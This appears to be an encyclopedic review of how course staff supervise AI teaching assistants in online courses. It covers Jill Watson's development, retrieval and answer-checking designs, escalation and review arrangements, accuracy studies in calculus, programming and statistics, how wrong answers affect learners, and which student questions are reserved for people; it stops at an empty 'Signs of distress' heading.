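# Human escalation and oversight of AI teaching assistants in online courses

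## AI teaching assistants in online courses and how staff supervise them

An AI teaching assistant is software that answers learners' questions about a particular course. Most current ones write their answers using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Georgia Tech put an early example on the forum of an online master's course in January 2016, and universities have since placed others in chat windows and inside programming exercises. Course staff (instructors, human teaching assistants and tutors) remain responsible for the course whatever the software does. They must decide which questions a person should answer, who checks the software's answers, and how to detect wrong ones.

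Online courses have a strong reason to want help from AI teaching assistants. In autumn 2016, Georgia Tech taught knowledge-based artificial intelligence on campus and online in parallel. *Jill Watson Doesn't Care if You're Pregnant* (Eicher, Polepeddi and Goel, 2017) reports 1,838 forum contributions from the campus section and 12,190 from the online one. *Jill Watson* (Goel and Polepeddi, 2018) puts the online section at about three times the size, so each online student contributed roughly twice as much on average. New threads grew more or less in step with enrolment (455 on campus, 1,201 online), so most of the extra text was replies and follow-ups, which staff still had to read. Online students also have no weekly class in which to ask questions, and they may live in any time zone.

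### Where questions arrive

Questions on a course forum are public, so classmates can answer them and staff can see both the questions and the AI assistant's replies. A chat window inside the course website is private, which may make it easier to ask a naive question, but no classmate can spot a bad answer. Staff learn of a bad answer only if the student complains or somebody reads the logs.

The third place for an assistant is the exercise. In *Closing the Loop*, Phung, Brooks and colleagues (2025) added an assistant to the coding notebook where students in a four-week online Python course at the University of Michigan wrote and ran their programs. Students pressed a button to request a planning, debugging or optimisation hint and could add a comment about the problem. For a debugging hint, the software first ran the student's code and used the output, so the student had less to explain.

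In the Michigan course, an AI hint took about 20 seconds, while a reply from the instructor took 13.5 hours on average. Most of that wait was time when the instructor was offline, so it was unrelated to how hard the question was. Once the instructor had opened a request, the reply took about 18 minutes. One member of a three-person team handled these requests for a class of 82. Any arrangement that sends questions to a person has to allow for such a wait.

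### How an assistant produces an answer

Before students can ask questions, staff upload the syllabus, slides, textbook chapters and perhaps lecture transcripts, and the software cuts them into passages. *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024) describes the language-model version of Georgia Tech's assistant of the same name, which uses passages of at least 500 characters that overlap by half. For each passage, the software stores an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. Staff also have to maintain the collection. In the course described in *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026), they spent six weeks preparing the assistant and then added new lecture material two to four times a week.

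When a student who has been asking about Assignment 2 types "When is it due?", Jill Watson first rewrites the question to include the assignment's name, because a search on the original words could return any deadline in the course. It then sorts the message by type. For course questions it searches the materials, to greetings it replies politely, and if a message fits no category it asks the student to rephrase. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a campus assistant that does this sorting by fixed rules where it can and uses the language model only for ambiguous messages. If "it" could refer to several things, CourseChat asks the student which one.

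In the next step, retrieval, the system finds passages in the course materials and gives them to the language model as the basis for its answer. Jill Watson takes the twenty passages closest to the question and supplies them five at a time, moving to the next five if the first batch yields no answer. CourseChat adds a reranker, a second model that scores each passage against the question, and discards passages below a minimum score set for the course. Students can see this relevance score, which is easy to misread. It measures only how well a passage matches the question, so an explanation built on a high-scoring passage can still be wrong.

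The model receives written instructions along with the passages. Jill Watson's instructions require it to use only the supplied text, to reply that it doesn't know if that text holds no answer, and to cite the document and page. They also include today's date so that the model can interpret phrases like "this week". Instructions can also set teaching policy, such as giving hints before solutions. Such policies matter because a reply with no factual error (a false statement about the subject or the course) may still be a pedagogical misfit, which is a true but unsuitable reply, such as a full solution for a learner who asked for a hint.

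In Jill Watson's design, the model then writes an answer, and another call to the model checks whether the retrieved passages imply it. If they don't, the student still gets the answer, with a warning that confidence is low and advice to verify it. A separate filter screens both questions and answers for abusive or dangerous content. The first deployed version lacked the low-confidence warning and the citations included in the published design. Answers took 6.8 seconds on average to deliver.

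Automatic checks of this sort catch some mistakes and miss others. Shapiro and Lindemann tried a stricter check on twelve saved cases. A candidate model had to return exact quotations from its sources, and a program verified the quotations before releasing the answer. Nine answers passed, one of which was materially wrong. The program withheld the other three, including a reply to a question that the materials could answer. A program can verify a quotation far more easily than it can verify the reasoning based on it.

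Knowing these steps helps staff because the remedy for a bad answer depends on which step failed. Shapiro and Lindemann list four problems: lost conversational context, a missing passage, a filter that rejected a useful passage, and a model that misstated a correct one. Uploading a missing handout fixes only the second problem.

When CourseChat finds nothing, it reports a gap in the evidence. When a student asked Jill Watson for a grading rubric that was not in its materials, it suggested checking the course website or contacting the instructor. That advice is sensible, but the student has to ask again elsewhere because the software did not pass the question to staff.

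### Jill Watson from 2016 to 2025

The first Jill Watson reused answers that human teaching assistants had given in earlier terms and did not compose its own. It stored these answers with the original questions, sorted into categories. The questions covered routine matters, such as the length of an assignment or which software libraries a project allowed. Every 15 minutes between 9 a.m. and 11 p.m., the program checked the forum for new questions. If it could place a question in a category with enough confidence and no human had replied yet, it posted the stored answer. Otherwise, it left the question to a person.

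"Enough confidence" meant more than 97%, according to both Goel and Polepeddi and Goel's (2020) *AI-Powered Learning*. Goel led the project and is an author of both accounts, so the second adds less support than an independent one would. The figure expressed the program's confidence that it had put the question in the right category, not the probability that its answer was right. Staff could treat it as a measure of accuracy only if they knew the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. The threshold limited the program to answering a small percentage of questions.

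Students did not know that Jill Watson was software until the end of term. The developers hid this so that students would ask questions naturally, and they had ethical approval for the deception. In ordinary teaching, the same deception would have a drawback, because students who believe a person has already answered them have no reason to ask for a person.

By Goel's figures, the program covered about 20% of forum questions in spring 2017 and over 96% in autumn 2019, after the team had rebuilt it to answer from the syllabus. The language-model version launched in autumn 2023 as a private chat within the course website. Maiti and Goel (2024), in *How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant*, report that questions in the knowledge-based AI course rose from an average of about 85 a term to 2,173. Part of that increase must come from the wider range of source material,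 since the older version drew only on the syllabus and the new one also had the textbook.

Use was very uneven. In spring 2024, about a third of the 223 students in that online course tried the assistant and asked 1,920 questions in total. In an English course at a community college, 60 students asked 32 questions. *Bidirectional Feedback-Based Personalization of Learning using Multi-tier AI* (Basu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that all deployments from autumn 2023 to May 2025 covered 24 class sections, 1,102 students and over 17,000 questions. Georgia Tech has kept extending the system, most recently with a component that handles more than text, according to *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (2026).

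The 1,920 questions in spring 2024 were three times the 640 forum answers that instructors and human assistants wrote for the same online course in autumn 2016, so reading every AI answer would be a substantial job for staff. The handling of doubtful cases also changed. The 2016 program left doubtful questions to a human, while the 2024 design delivers the doubtful answer with a warning. The learner must then check the answer, despite usually being the person least able to do so.

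### Four forms of supervision

Staff can step in at different points, and most real arrangements combine more than one.

*Escalation at the learner's request* happens when a student decides the AI's answer isn't good enough and asks for a person. In an example from Phung and colleagues, a student had to find the three airlines with the most flights and the lowest percentage of delays. The AI hint suggested ranking by each measure and sorting by both. The student marked it unhelpful and wrote to the instructor that the sorting itself was the problem. The instructor explained how to sort by two columns and linked to a worked example. The hint was not wrong, but it didn't explain the step where the student was stuck, and only the student could know which step that was.

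A *routing rule* is a stated condition that determines whether the AI answers a question, its answer waits for approval, or a person takes over. Jill Watson's 97% threshold was one example. A rule can also go by topic, so that any question about grades goes to the instructor regardless of the software's confidence score. The main advantage of rules is that they don't depend on the learner to take any initiative, but they fail when a question doesn't resemble the cases their designers anticipated.

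With *review before release*, staff approve, edit or replace an AI answer before the learner sees it. *Oversight in Action* (2024) describes an instructor who worked this way on a discussion forum. When a student asked about one detail of an assignment, the AI drafted a long reply with a code example. The instructor deleted the code, which the question had not called for, before posting the reply. Review makes learners wait for a person, as they did before there was any AI, and it only helps if the reviewer reads the draft carefully. Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output without the checking needed to notice its mistakes, can turn approval into a formality.

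In *review after release*, the learner gets the answer at once, and staff endorse, correct or delete it later. Jill Watson switched to this arrangement in March 2016, during its first term. Before then, a person checked each answer before it was posted; afterwards, the program posted by itself, and human assistants who saw its posts could add a correction. Students seem to value the later check. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, Barghorn, Friedli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 105 students in a campus calculus course in Lausanne, where a forum assistant gave immediate answers, and found that students still relied on the instructor's verification to trust them. The weakness of later review is that a student may act on a wrong answer before anyone corrects it.

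All four deal with one question at a time. Staff can also monitor the whole course, looking across many conversations for patterns that no single answer would reveal. In *From Misunderstandings to Learning Opportunities* (2025), AI searches forum posts for misunderstandings that several students share, and instructors judge whether they are genuine before acting on them. *Generalizing a Highly Configurable Analytics Pipeline to Replicate and Support Educational Research* (2026) describes software at Georgia Tech that combines Jill Watson's chat logs with course records and student demographics. Researchers have used those data to study who adopts the assistant and whether adopters do better in the course.

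### What makes a question complex

A common proposal is that the AI should answer simple questions and people should answer complex ones. The OECD's *Generative AI as a teaching assistant* (2026), for instance, recommends passing queries to people when they need more nuanced interpretation or context, such as those involving complex conceptual misunderstandings or unique personal circumstances. These examples have little in common except that software may handle them badly. Maiti and Goel use complexity to mean the level of thinking a question demands, from recalling a fact to evaluating an argument. By that measure, "When is the project due?" is one of the simplest questions, but the AI can't answer it if nobody has uploaded the date.

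Some questions are complex because the subject matter is hard. For example, it takes expertise to explain well why a higher discount rate lowers the value of an investment. An AI assistant can reasonably attempt such questions, since better materials or a better model may improve its answers. When a person is needed, the question should go to someone who knows the subject, and a human teaching assistant who took the course last year may not know enough.

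Sometimes an assistant struggles with a question only because it lacks context. JeepyTA, the University of Pennsylvania assistant in the OECD chapter, had limited success at debugging in some cases, possibly because it could not see the datasets that students were using. Asking the student for the missing information is a better first response than escalating the question immediately, because the instructor will need it too. If the information is missing from the course materials, staff can add it once so that later students do not have the same problem.

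A request for an extension or a new grade may be easy to understand, but an AI assistant lacks the authority to approve it. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes a design for an assistant called PeteChat, which explains why a student lost points before the student can request a regrade. Human teaching assistants keep full discretion over the grade. Greater accuracy would not change this division, because an assistant that stated the policy perfectly would still not be entitled to make exceptions to it.

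A student who mentions an illness or a death in the family may need privacy, a sympathetic reader and perhaps a referral to a support service. A correct statement of the late-work policy can be the wrong reply. Staff also cannot count on software to notice such messages. An early Jill Watson that welcomed new students could respond to a man who said he would soon be a father for the first time, but it had no specific response to "I'm pregnant", because its developers had built it from past posts in a programme where under 14% of students identified as female. Eicher and colleagues concluded that humans working alongside the system were invaluable for such uncommon cases.

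One message can be complex in several of these ways. For example, a student might write, "I was in hospital last week, my third function still won't run, and can I hand it in on Friday?" An assistant with access to the code could offer a debugging hint within seconds. The instructor decides the deadline, and the hospital stay is a reason for a person to read the whole message soon. A system would hold back the hint if it labeled the message only as "complex", and would miss the deadline request and the hospital stay if it labeled it only as a coding question.

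## Measuring how accurate the answers are

Before relying on an assistant, staff can give it questions that earlier students asked and have instructors rate the answers. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) points out that many tools reach students without this step. The calculus course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, provides a detailed example of how to do it. Most of the evidence on accuracy, including this example, comes from campus courses with online forums, but some of the experiments on how wrong answers affect learners took place in online settings.

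### Building a test from past questions

The calculus course puts its lecture notes on a website, with a discussion space for every paragraph and exercise. Students posted more than 3,000 questions there over two semesters. Barghorn and colleagues kept 2,738 of these with their answers, used 2,588 to train and tune their models, and held back 150 for the test. The two sets have to stay separate because a model may reproduce answers it saw in training. Each test item consisted of the student's question, the passage or exercise it referred to, and the answer staff had given.

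The course instructor, who had taught for over 20 years, picked the 150 questions by hand to be representative and sorted them by difficulty. Easy questions can be answered in one or two sentences. Most questions were medium, which means they need an explanation that draws on several concepts. Hard questions are deep conceptual ones that often go beyond the passage the student is reading. Raters also recorded what each student wanted. About half (49%) wanted an explanation, 24% wanted their work checked and 9% wanted a hint. The rest wanted a correction, a clarification or a full solution, or their intent was unclear.

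These labels matter because an overall average mainly reflects the most common kind of question. An assistant that explains well but gives bad hints could still get a respectable average, which would mislead staff in a course where students mostly ask for hints.

An instructor who hand-picks questions may unintentionally favour clear or interesting ones. Van Mullem and colleagues instead drew 200 questions at random from the 1,140 that students posted on Dodona, a platform for learning to code, during one semester of an introductory Python course. A random sample represents the semester's questions more fairly, if the researchers keep every question in it.

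Test sets rarely cover the full range of questions students ask. Van Mullem and colleagues dropped 30 of their 200 questions because these contained personal information, lacked context or concerned other matters, such as grades. Barghorn and colleagues removed questions about lecture logistics. Both exclusions make sense in a test of subject knowledge, but they remove many of the questions that most need a person. A good score on such a test doesn't show how the assistant would respond to a student who has been ill or wants a new grade. Staff deciding what to escalate should keep these questions, with names and private details removed, and score them separately.

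The EPFL instructor needed about 3.5 hours to rate 40 answers from one model, or roughly five minutes per answer, so the team worked in two rounds. In the first, the instructor alone compared several models on 40 questions. In the second, a panel of five calculus instructors rated only the best model's answers to all 150 questions. All five rated the same 50 answers, and pairs of them rated another 25. If the other 75 had one rater each, the panel produced 375 ratings, which would take about 33 hours at the instructor's earlier pace. Anyone copying this design should use different questions in the two rounds, because a model chosen for its good results on certain questions will look slightly better than it is when tested on them again.

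### Three ways an answer can fail

One student in the calculus course asked whether a test that compares two series could use the limit of b/a instead of a/b. The instructor replied in one sentence that it could, and that this changed nothing, because the aim was only to see that the limit was not zero. The model also said yes, but it then explained how the two limits relate, went through the cases where the limit is zero or infinite, and added a conclusion that repeated the point twice, so a student who wanted a quick confirmation would have had to search for it.

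Marking answers only as right or wrong would not capture this problem, so the EPFL panel scored several qualities separately. *Correctness* covers factual errors. A fully correct answer had no conceptual mistakes, although raters tolerated small arithmetic slips that did not affect understanding. *Completeness* covers omissions, such as explaining the right theorem but never saying whether the student's series meets its conditions. Raters also judged whether the answer stayed on topic and whether it gave the kind of help the student had asked for. Failing on either of these last two points is a form of pedagogical misfit.

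*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) warns against a more specific kind of misfit, hypercritical feedback, which lists every slip when it would help the student more to hear about the main conceptual mistake. It also recommends that a system say when it does not understand a question or cannot tell whether a solution is right. This gives the student a reason to ask a person.

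Sometimes an answer fails because it gives away the solution. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, rated feedback to students who had to describe in plain English what a piece of code does. One student had described a short function line by line but missed its overall purpose. The feedback included advice to think at a higher level, followed by a note in brackets that the function always prints the smaller number first. It got full marks for guidance but none for concealing the answer, because the note left the student nothing to work out.

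Trained raters can score teaching quality fairly consistently. *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rubric for AI answers on course forums, with five levels that run from clearing up a confusion to getting students to build knowledge together. Two graduate students in education practised on 20 answers, discussed their disagreements, and then rated 600 answers to 300 real questions from 85 courses. Their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed by more than one point in only 1.8% of cases.

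The answers in the same study came from Llama 3, an older open model, working without course materials. When the researchers added ten similar posts by classmates to the model's input, ratings on the first four levels went down. Staff should therefore repeat the test after any change to the model's input, even one that seems certain to help.

### What the calculus test found

The panel judged 75.3% of the model's 150 answers fully correct, another 12% mostly correct, and the remaining 19 wrong. It rated 64% of them complete and 14.7% partly complete. A third were clear and focused, while 43.3% were wordy but relevant. Only 44.7% fully matched what the student had asked for.

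In the test, 113 answers (75.3%) were fully correct and 67 (44.7%) fully matched the student's intent. Even if all 67 were also fully correct, at least 46 correct answers, nearly a third of the test, did not fully match what the student asked for. A measurement of factual accuracy alone would have counted those answers as successes.

Most of the mismatches arose because the model tended to explain at length whatever the question. This suited students who wanted an explanation, a correction or a full solution. It worked less well for students who wanted a hint, a clarification or a check of their result, and requests for hints and checks together made up a third of the questions. The model did best on questions of medium difficulty. It explained too much on easy ones, and on hard ones it often found the right topic but didn't go deep enough. When the course later put the model on its live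 forum, the instructor deleted answers more often because they were unsuitable than because they were false.

The raters judged the model's answer as good as or better than the staff answer in 36% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because the raters saw both answers and knew from the survey which was which. One of the five raters was also the instructor whose answers served as the standard. Either fact could have biased the ratings towards staff. But staff had written their answers briefly, with hundreds of other questions waiting, so some raters may have preferred the model's longer explanations.

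How far staff can trust such ratings depends partly on how well instructors agree. On the 50 questions that all five instructors rated, agreement was 92% for correctness, 86% for completeness and 62% for relevance. Two people who assigned the three correctness labels at random, in the proportions found here, would agree about 60% of the time, so 92% is still good. The low figure for relevance is easy to explain, since instructors can differ on whether extra detail is useful.

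The instructors also said that the model's factual errors were typically subtle, so a student working alone might well miss them.

### How precise is 75.3%?

Another 150 questions from the same course would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much such scores vary. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n the number of questions. With p = 0.753 and n = 150, the standard error is about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 68% to 82%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions, or 600.

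Results for particular kinds of question are much less precise. Hints made up 9% of the test, or about 14 questions. If an assistant handled half of those well, the interval around its score would extend about 26 points either way. Instructors who care about hints should therefore collect more questions of that kind and report their results separately.

The interval reflects only random sampling error. It doesn't account for the instructor's choice of questions, new exercises next year, or mistakes in the ratings.

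The 75.3% figure is the accuracy of one system, not of AI in general. Barghorn and colleagues chose from small and medium models that a university can run on its own machines, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then fine-tuned several of these, training them further on the course's own questions and answers. After the instructor compared the results, they chose the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek R1 for the panel to rate. They estimated that their system cost about 56 times less to run than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel did not rate a frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the same questions. Such a model might well make fewer mathematical errors, but staff would have to test whether it would be better at giving a short hint when a student wants one.

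Local hosting protects student data, but price is a weak reason to choose a small model at this volume of questions. Van Mullem and colleagues calculated that Gemini 3 Flash would have answered all 1,140 questions in their Python course for $5.67. The most expensive model they tried cost about 4.2 cents a question, or about $48 for the semester.

### AI answers against staff answers in programming

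The Python study tested whether current models answer as well as the people who taught the course. One expert first wrote a reference answer to each of the 170 remaining questions, with time to check that the suggested fix worked. Answers from models and from the course's educators were then scored from 0 to 5 on how well they covered the teaching points in the reference. Educators averaged 2.925 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335. Most other recent models also scored higher than the educators, but GPT-5 mini did not. Gemma-27B, an older model that a university can run locally, scored 1.82.

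The spread of scores is more informative than the averages. In a run with minimal reasoning, about 82% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers scored 3 or higher, compared with about 65% of the educators' answers. The rest, roughly one in six of the model's answers and one in three of the educators', missed much of what the expert considered important. If a course treats staff answers as perfect, it will hold its assistant to a standard its staff don't meet.

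This does not necessarily mean that the model teaches better, because the educators were answering under time pressure and answers score higher when they cover more points. In one exchange, a student's program converted angles to radians but never stored the results. An educator pointed this out three minutes after the student asked, and the student thanked them. A longer answer might have covered more points without helping that student any more.

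The comparison is also uneven, because educators had answered only 134 of the 170 questions. Students had solved the others themselves or marked them as no longer relevant, and those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. An automated judge assigned all the scores, and on a separate set of answers it gave the same score as an expert only 55% of the time. Most of its other scores were within a point of the expert's, but the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and the educators is only 0.41 points.

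Chen and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in some respects. They recruited nine teaching assistants from an introductory Python course at the University of Illinois and asked each to write feedback on 30 student answers, with no time limit. OpenAI's o1 model wrote feedback on all 90 answers in the study. Three researchers scored every message without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They gave up to two points for each of five qualities: acknowledging what was right, identifying a flaw, offering guidance, not giving away the solution and sounding conversational.

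The model averaged 8.50 out of 10. The teaching assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, with a mean of about 7.9, and two of the nine scored higher than the model. Experience did not explain the differences. The best assistant had worked on the course for four semesters, but the one with five semesters scored 7.03. Whether AI feedback is better than staff feedback therefore depends a good deal on which assistant would otherwise have written it.

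Because of this range, escalating a question to whichever teaching assistant is free will sometimes replace a decent AI answer with a worse human one. Staff can check for this by adding their own past answers to the test, without names and mixed in with the AI's.

### Errors in feedback on student work

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined how often GPT-4 made errors when checking students' answers against a correct solution it had been given, a task that should be easier than answering an open question. Seventy students in a campus statistics course in Munich took a mock exam of 38 exercises, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on each answer. Of 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (7%) contained at least one error.

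Most of the errors were in feedback to students who had made a mistake. About 11% of the feedback on incorrect answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on correct answers, so the students who most needed a reliable explanation were also the most likely to get a flawed one.

The errors also clustered in certain exercises. Thirteen of the 38 exercises produced none, while two produced more than 30 each. In one of those two, the model looked up quartiles in a table from earlier in the exam instead of the one the question referred to. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household has children) as a count of children. Staff could have caught both problems by reading a few responses to each exercise, then fixed them by rewriting the exercise or its instructions. This clustering is a good reason to spread a test across all the exercises in a course.

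Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from errors that they probably can't. Ten students who gave a regression coefficient as 0.3021 euros were told that they were wrong and that the right answer was 30 cents. That is annoying, but most of them would recognize the error. A fluent but mistaken explanation of an ordinal variable is more worrying, because a first-term student has little to check it against. In the chi-squared exercise, the model's output paired the formula from the official solution with an explanation of a different method. Each part was valid by itself, so a confused student could easily have blamed their own understanding.

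The 7% figure is uncertain. The authors counted explanations likely to mislead a beginner as errors, which pushes the number up. But only one of them read all 2,389 pieces, and a second checked just those the first had flagged, so the count leaves out any errors the first reader missed. Students' opinions, such as the end-of-course survey in which 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful, would have been a poor substitute for this reading.

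In a programming course, staff can check some kinds of AI feedback by running code. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, gave some students on a US campus a short written hint when their programs failed. Others got a test case, an input with its expected output, meant to show where the program went wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, produced both the hints and the test cases.

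Of 442 written hints, another AI model labelled 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2% incorrect. Only 66% of the test cases were valid, meaning that the student's program failed them and a correct reference program passed. The reference program also failed another 24%, so their expected output was wrong, and a student who trusted one might have broken working code. The remaining 10% exposed no fault in the student's program.

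Students who received written hints were more likely to reach a correct solution eventually than those who got no AI help. The researchers found no such difference for students who received test cases. They warn against reading these results as cause and effect, because only students with failing programs received any help. Staff can still act on the test-case result. A program that runs each test case against the reference solution could discard most of the bad ones before students see them.

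### Why these percentages cannot be ranked

The table shows why comparing the figures does not establish that AI is more reliable in statistics than in calculus.

| What the AI wrote | Who or what judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to calculus forum questions | Five calculus instructors | 75.3% fully correct |
| Answers to questions about Python code | An AI judge, using one expert's reference answers | 3.335 out of 5 |
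| Feedback on descriptions of code | Three researchers who did not know the writer | 8.50 out of 10 |
| Feedback on statistics exam answers | One author, with a second checking flagged errors | 93% without an error |
| Written debugging hints | An AI judge | 92.5% helpful |
| Test cases for failing programs | A reference program | 66% valid |

Each row defines success differently. A helpful hint can leave out most of what the student needs to know, so the EPFL scheme might count it as incomplete. The tasks also differ in how much the model had to work out. GPT-4 had the correct solution to every statistics exercise, while the calculus model had only the question and a passage of notes. A score of 3.335 out of 5 does not mean that the model was right 67% of the time, because the scale measures how much of an expert's answer a reply covers.

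In the calculus test, the accuracy of the same 150 answers depended heavily on how it was defined. 87.3% were correct if "mostly correct" answers count, and 75.3% if they don't. 64% were complete, and 44.7% fully matched the student's intent. Someone selling the system could accurately quote the 87.3% figure, while someone opposing it could accurately quote 44.7%.

A comparison between two assistants is meaningful when both answer the same questions and the same people rate the answers by the same rules. The most useful number is then how many questions one assistant succeeded on and the other failed. If their results differ on only a handful of 150 questions, staff can't tell from the test which assistant is better.

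Results also go out of date. The Python comparison tested the newest models in these studies, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, but their makers have since released newer ones. A course choosing an assistant in late 2026 will probably use a model that none of these studies measured. Newer Gemini models tended to score higher. About 59% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers scored 3 or more out of 5, against about 82% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the gains were shrinking among the best models, and these results cover only introductory Python.

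Most of the accuracy figures come from mathematics, statistics and programming, where experts can often agree on what is right. Other subjects may be harder. The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* describes a chatbot that kept giving law students inaccurate, misleading and sometimes incorrect feedback. A good result in a programming course is weak evidence that an assistant will be accurate in a law course.

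### What wrong answers do to learners

An error rate measures how often an assistant is wrong, but the harm depends on how learners respond. In the best case, they notice the mistake and learn from working out what is wrong. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues controlled how often the feedback was wrong to test how learners respond.

Researchers randomly assigned 252 learners on an online mathematics platform to four groups. Everyone worked through twelve problems. One group got AI feedback that was always accurate, another got feedback that was wrong half the time, a third got feedback that was always wrong, and the fourth got no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson so the researchers could measure how much they improved.

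Learners whose feedback was always wrong and learners whose feedback was always accurate both improved significantly more than those with no feedback. The always-wrong group also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed a problem with the feedback and thought harder about the material. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising bad feedback, which is a concern for courses that offer an assistant mainly to beginners.

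This result does not justify deploying an inaccurate assistant. Learners can easily notice feedback that is always wrong, but a real assistant is usually right, which makes its occasional errors harder to spot. The group with half its feedback wrong was closer to that situation, and the researchers did not report a significant gain for it. With only about 63 learners per group, though, the lack of a significant gain may be due to chance. No group received feedback that was wrong 7% or 12% of the time, which would be more typical of the systems described above.

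A second experiment had more worrying results. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied how people cope with a chatbot's factual errors while learning a technical subject online. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even though they had an incentive to do so and a way to check. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

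Wrong help did much more damage here than in the mathematics experiment, possibly because learners who rely on a chatbot to explain new material have no ideas of their own to compare with its answers. Learners who have already tried a problem can compare the feedback with their own thinking. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. The reporting figure may also understate how many learners noticed mistakes, since some may have noticed one and not reported it. However, the drop in practice scores suggests that many of the errors did mislead people.

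*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up paper by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), gives three reasons from earlier research why learners miss such errors: they trust the chatbot too much, they already have enough to think about, and they want to finish the task. Chatbots add to the problem by sounding equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

Some errors are worse than others. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites earlier research in which feedback that called a wrong answer correct had negative effects on students, who also found this error harder to detect. That makes sense, because a student who is told that a wrong answer is right has less reason to recheck it than one who is told that a right answer is wrong. Students asked for verification in nearly a quarter of the calculus questions, so this error could easily arise on a forum. Staff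 running a test should include some wrong solutions from past students and count separately how often the assistant approves them.

Many assistants carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which would be useful if it made learners more careful. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a warning with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. A cartoon fox gave hints on algebra problems. Some pupils read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. All pupils got the same hints, which contained no errors.

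Pupils who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for those who didn't. They made about as many mistakes as the others and spent about as long on each step. The researchers could not report on learning, because cancelled classes kept many pupils from taking the final test. The fox was always right, so the experiment also can't show whether a warning helps anyone catch a real error. Asking the same source for more help, as these pupils did, would be a poor way to check an assistant whose hints were sometimes wrong.

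## Questions that must go to a person

Staff should handle some questions no matter how well the assistant could answer them. A grade appeal needs someone who can change the grade, and a learner in danger needs someone who can act outside the chat. Accuracy tests tend to leave these questions out, so they are little help in choosing them. The reasons for reserving them for staff come from law, official guidance and the harm a mistake could do, with hardly any evidence from trials. Among the rules covered here, the US one applies directly to online courses, England's standards address schools and colleges, and the EU's AI Act covers education at every level.

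### The reserved questions

The times in this table are suggestions, and a university's own deadlines override them.

| Question | Who should take it | How soon | What the assistant should say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress or danger | Emergency services if life is at risk, otherwise the safeguarding lead or student support service | At once | Where to get human help now, and when staff will read the message |
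| Grade dispute | The marker, then a second marker | Before the appeal deadline | How to appeal and by when, with no opinion on the grade |
| Extension | The instructor | Before the work is due | The late-work policy, and that nobody has approved the request yet |
| Disability accommodation | The disability office | Within a working day, or sooner before an exam | How to reach the office, and that the chat is no place for medical details |
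| Suspected misconduct | The instructor, then the academic integrity office | Within a working day, or at once during an exam | The general rule, with no accusation |
| Complaint | A programme head or complaints office with no part in the matter | Within a working day | How to complain formally and who will see it |
| Error in the course | Whoever maintains the materials | Within hours if a deadline depends on it | What seems to be wrong, and that staff will confirm |

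The main danger with extensions is that a student may mistake a correct answer about the policy for permission. A student who learns at 10 p.m. that "extensions are available for illness" may stop working on an assignment due at midnight. The assistant should record when the request arrived, tell the student that staff haven't decided yet, and suggest submitting whatever is ready. Staff can then judge the request by when the student sent it, even if they read it the next morning. Requests for disability accommodations should go to a different office because they may involve medical evidence, and the instructor only needs to know what adjustment to make.

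An assistant can explain which points a student lost without changing the grade, as the PeteChat design does. If it also comments on whether the grade was fair, the marker has to deal with a second opinion from software that isn't responsible for the result. If AI helped with the marking, asking the same AI to review the grade would be a poor check because it may well repeat any mistake it made.

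Not every message about misconduct needs to go to a person. The assistant can answer a student who asks whether discussing homework with a friend counts as cheating, if the course policy covers it. A report about a named classmate should go to staff privately, and if it appears on a public forum, staff need a quick way to hide it. Sometimes a student pastes in what looks like a live exam question. The assistant can't determine whether it comes from today's exam or a practice paper, so the instructor should see the text before anyone accuses the student.

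Complaints need their own route so that those about the instructor don't go to the instructor. Complaints about the assistant should also reach a person, preferably one who can switch it off.

An assistant that answers from the course materials may repeat their errors to everyone who asks. For example, if the syllabus gives 12 May as a deadline and the assignment page gives 14 May, the assistant may quote either date, with a page reference. It should instead give both dates and say where each one appears. Staff should then correct the materials and tell the whole class, because a private reply would help only the student who noticed.

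All of these arrangements depend on the software passing the message on. If an assistant can only advise the student to contact the instructor, as Jill Watson did, it should not imply that somebody has received the question. If the message also contains an ordinary question, the assistant can still answer that part.

### Signs of distress

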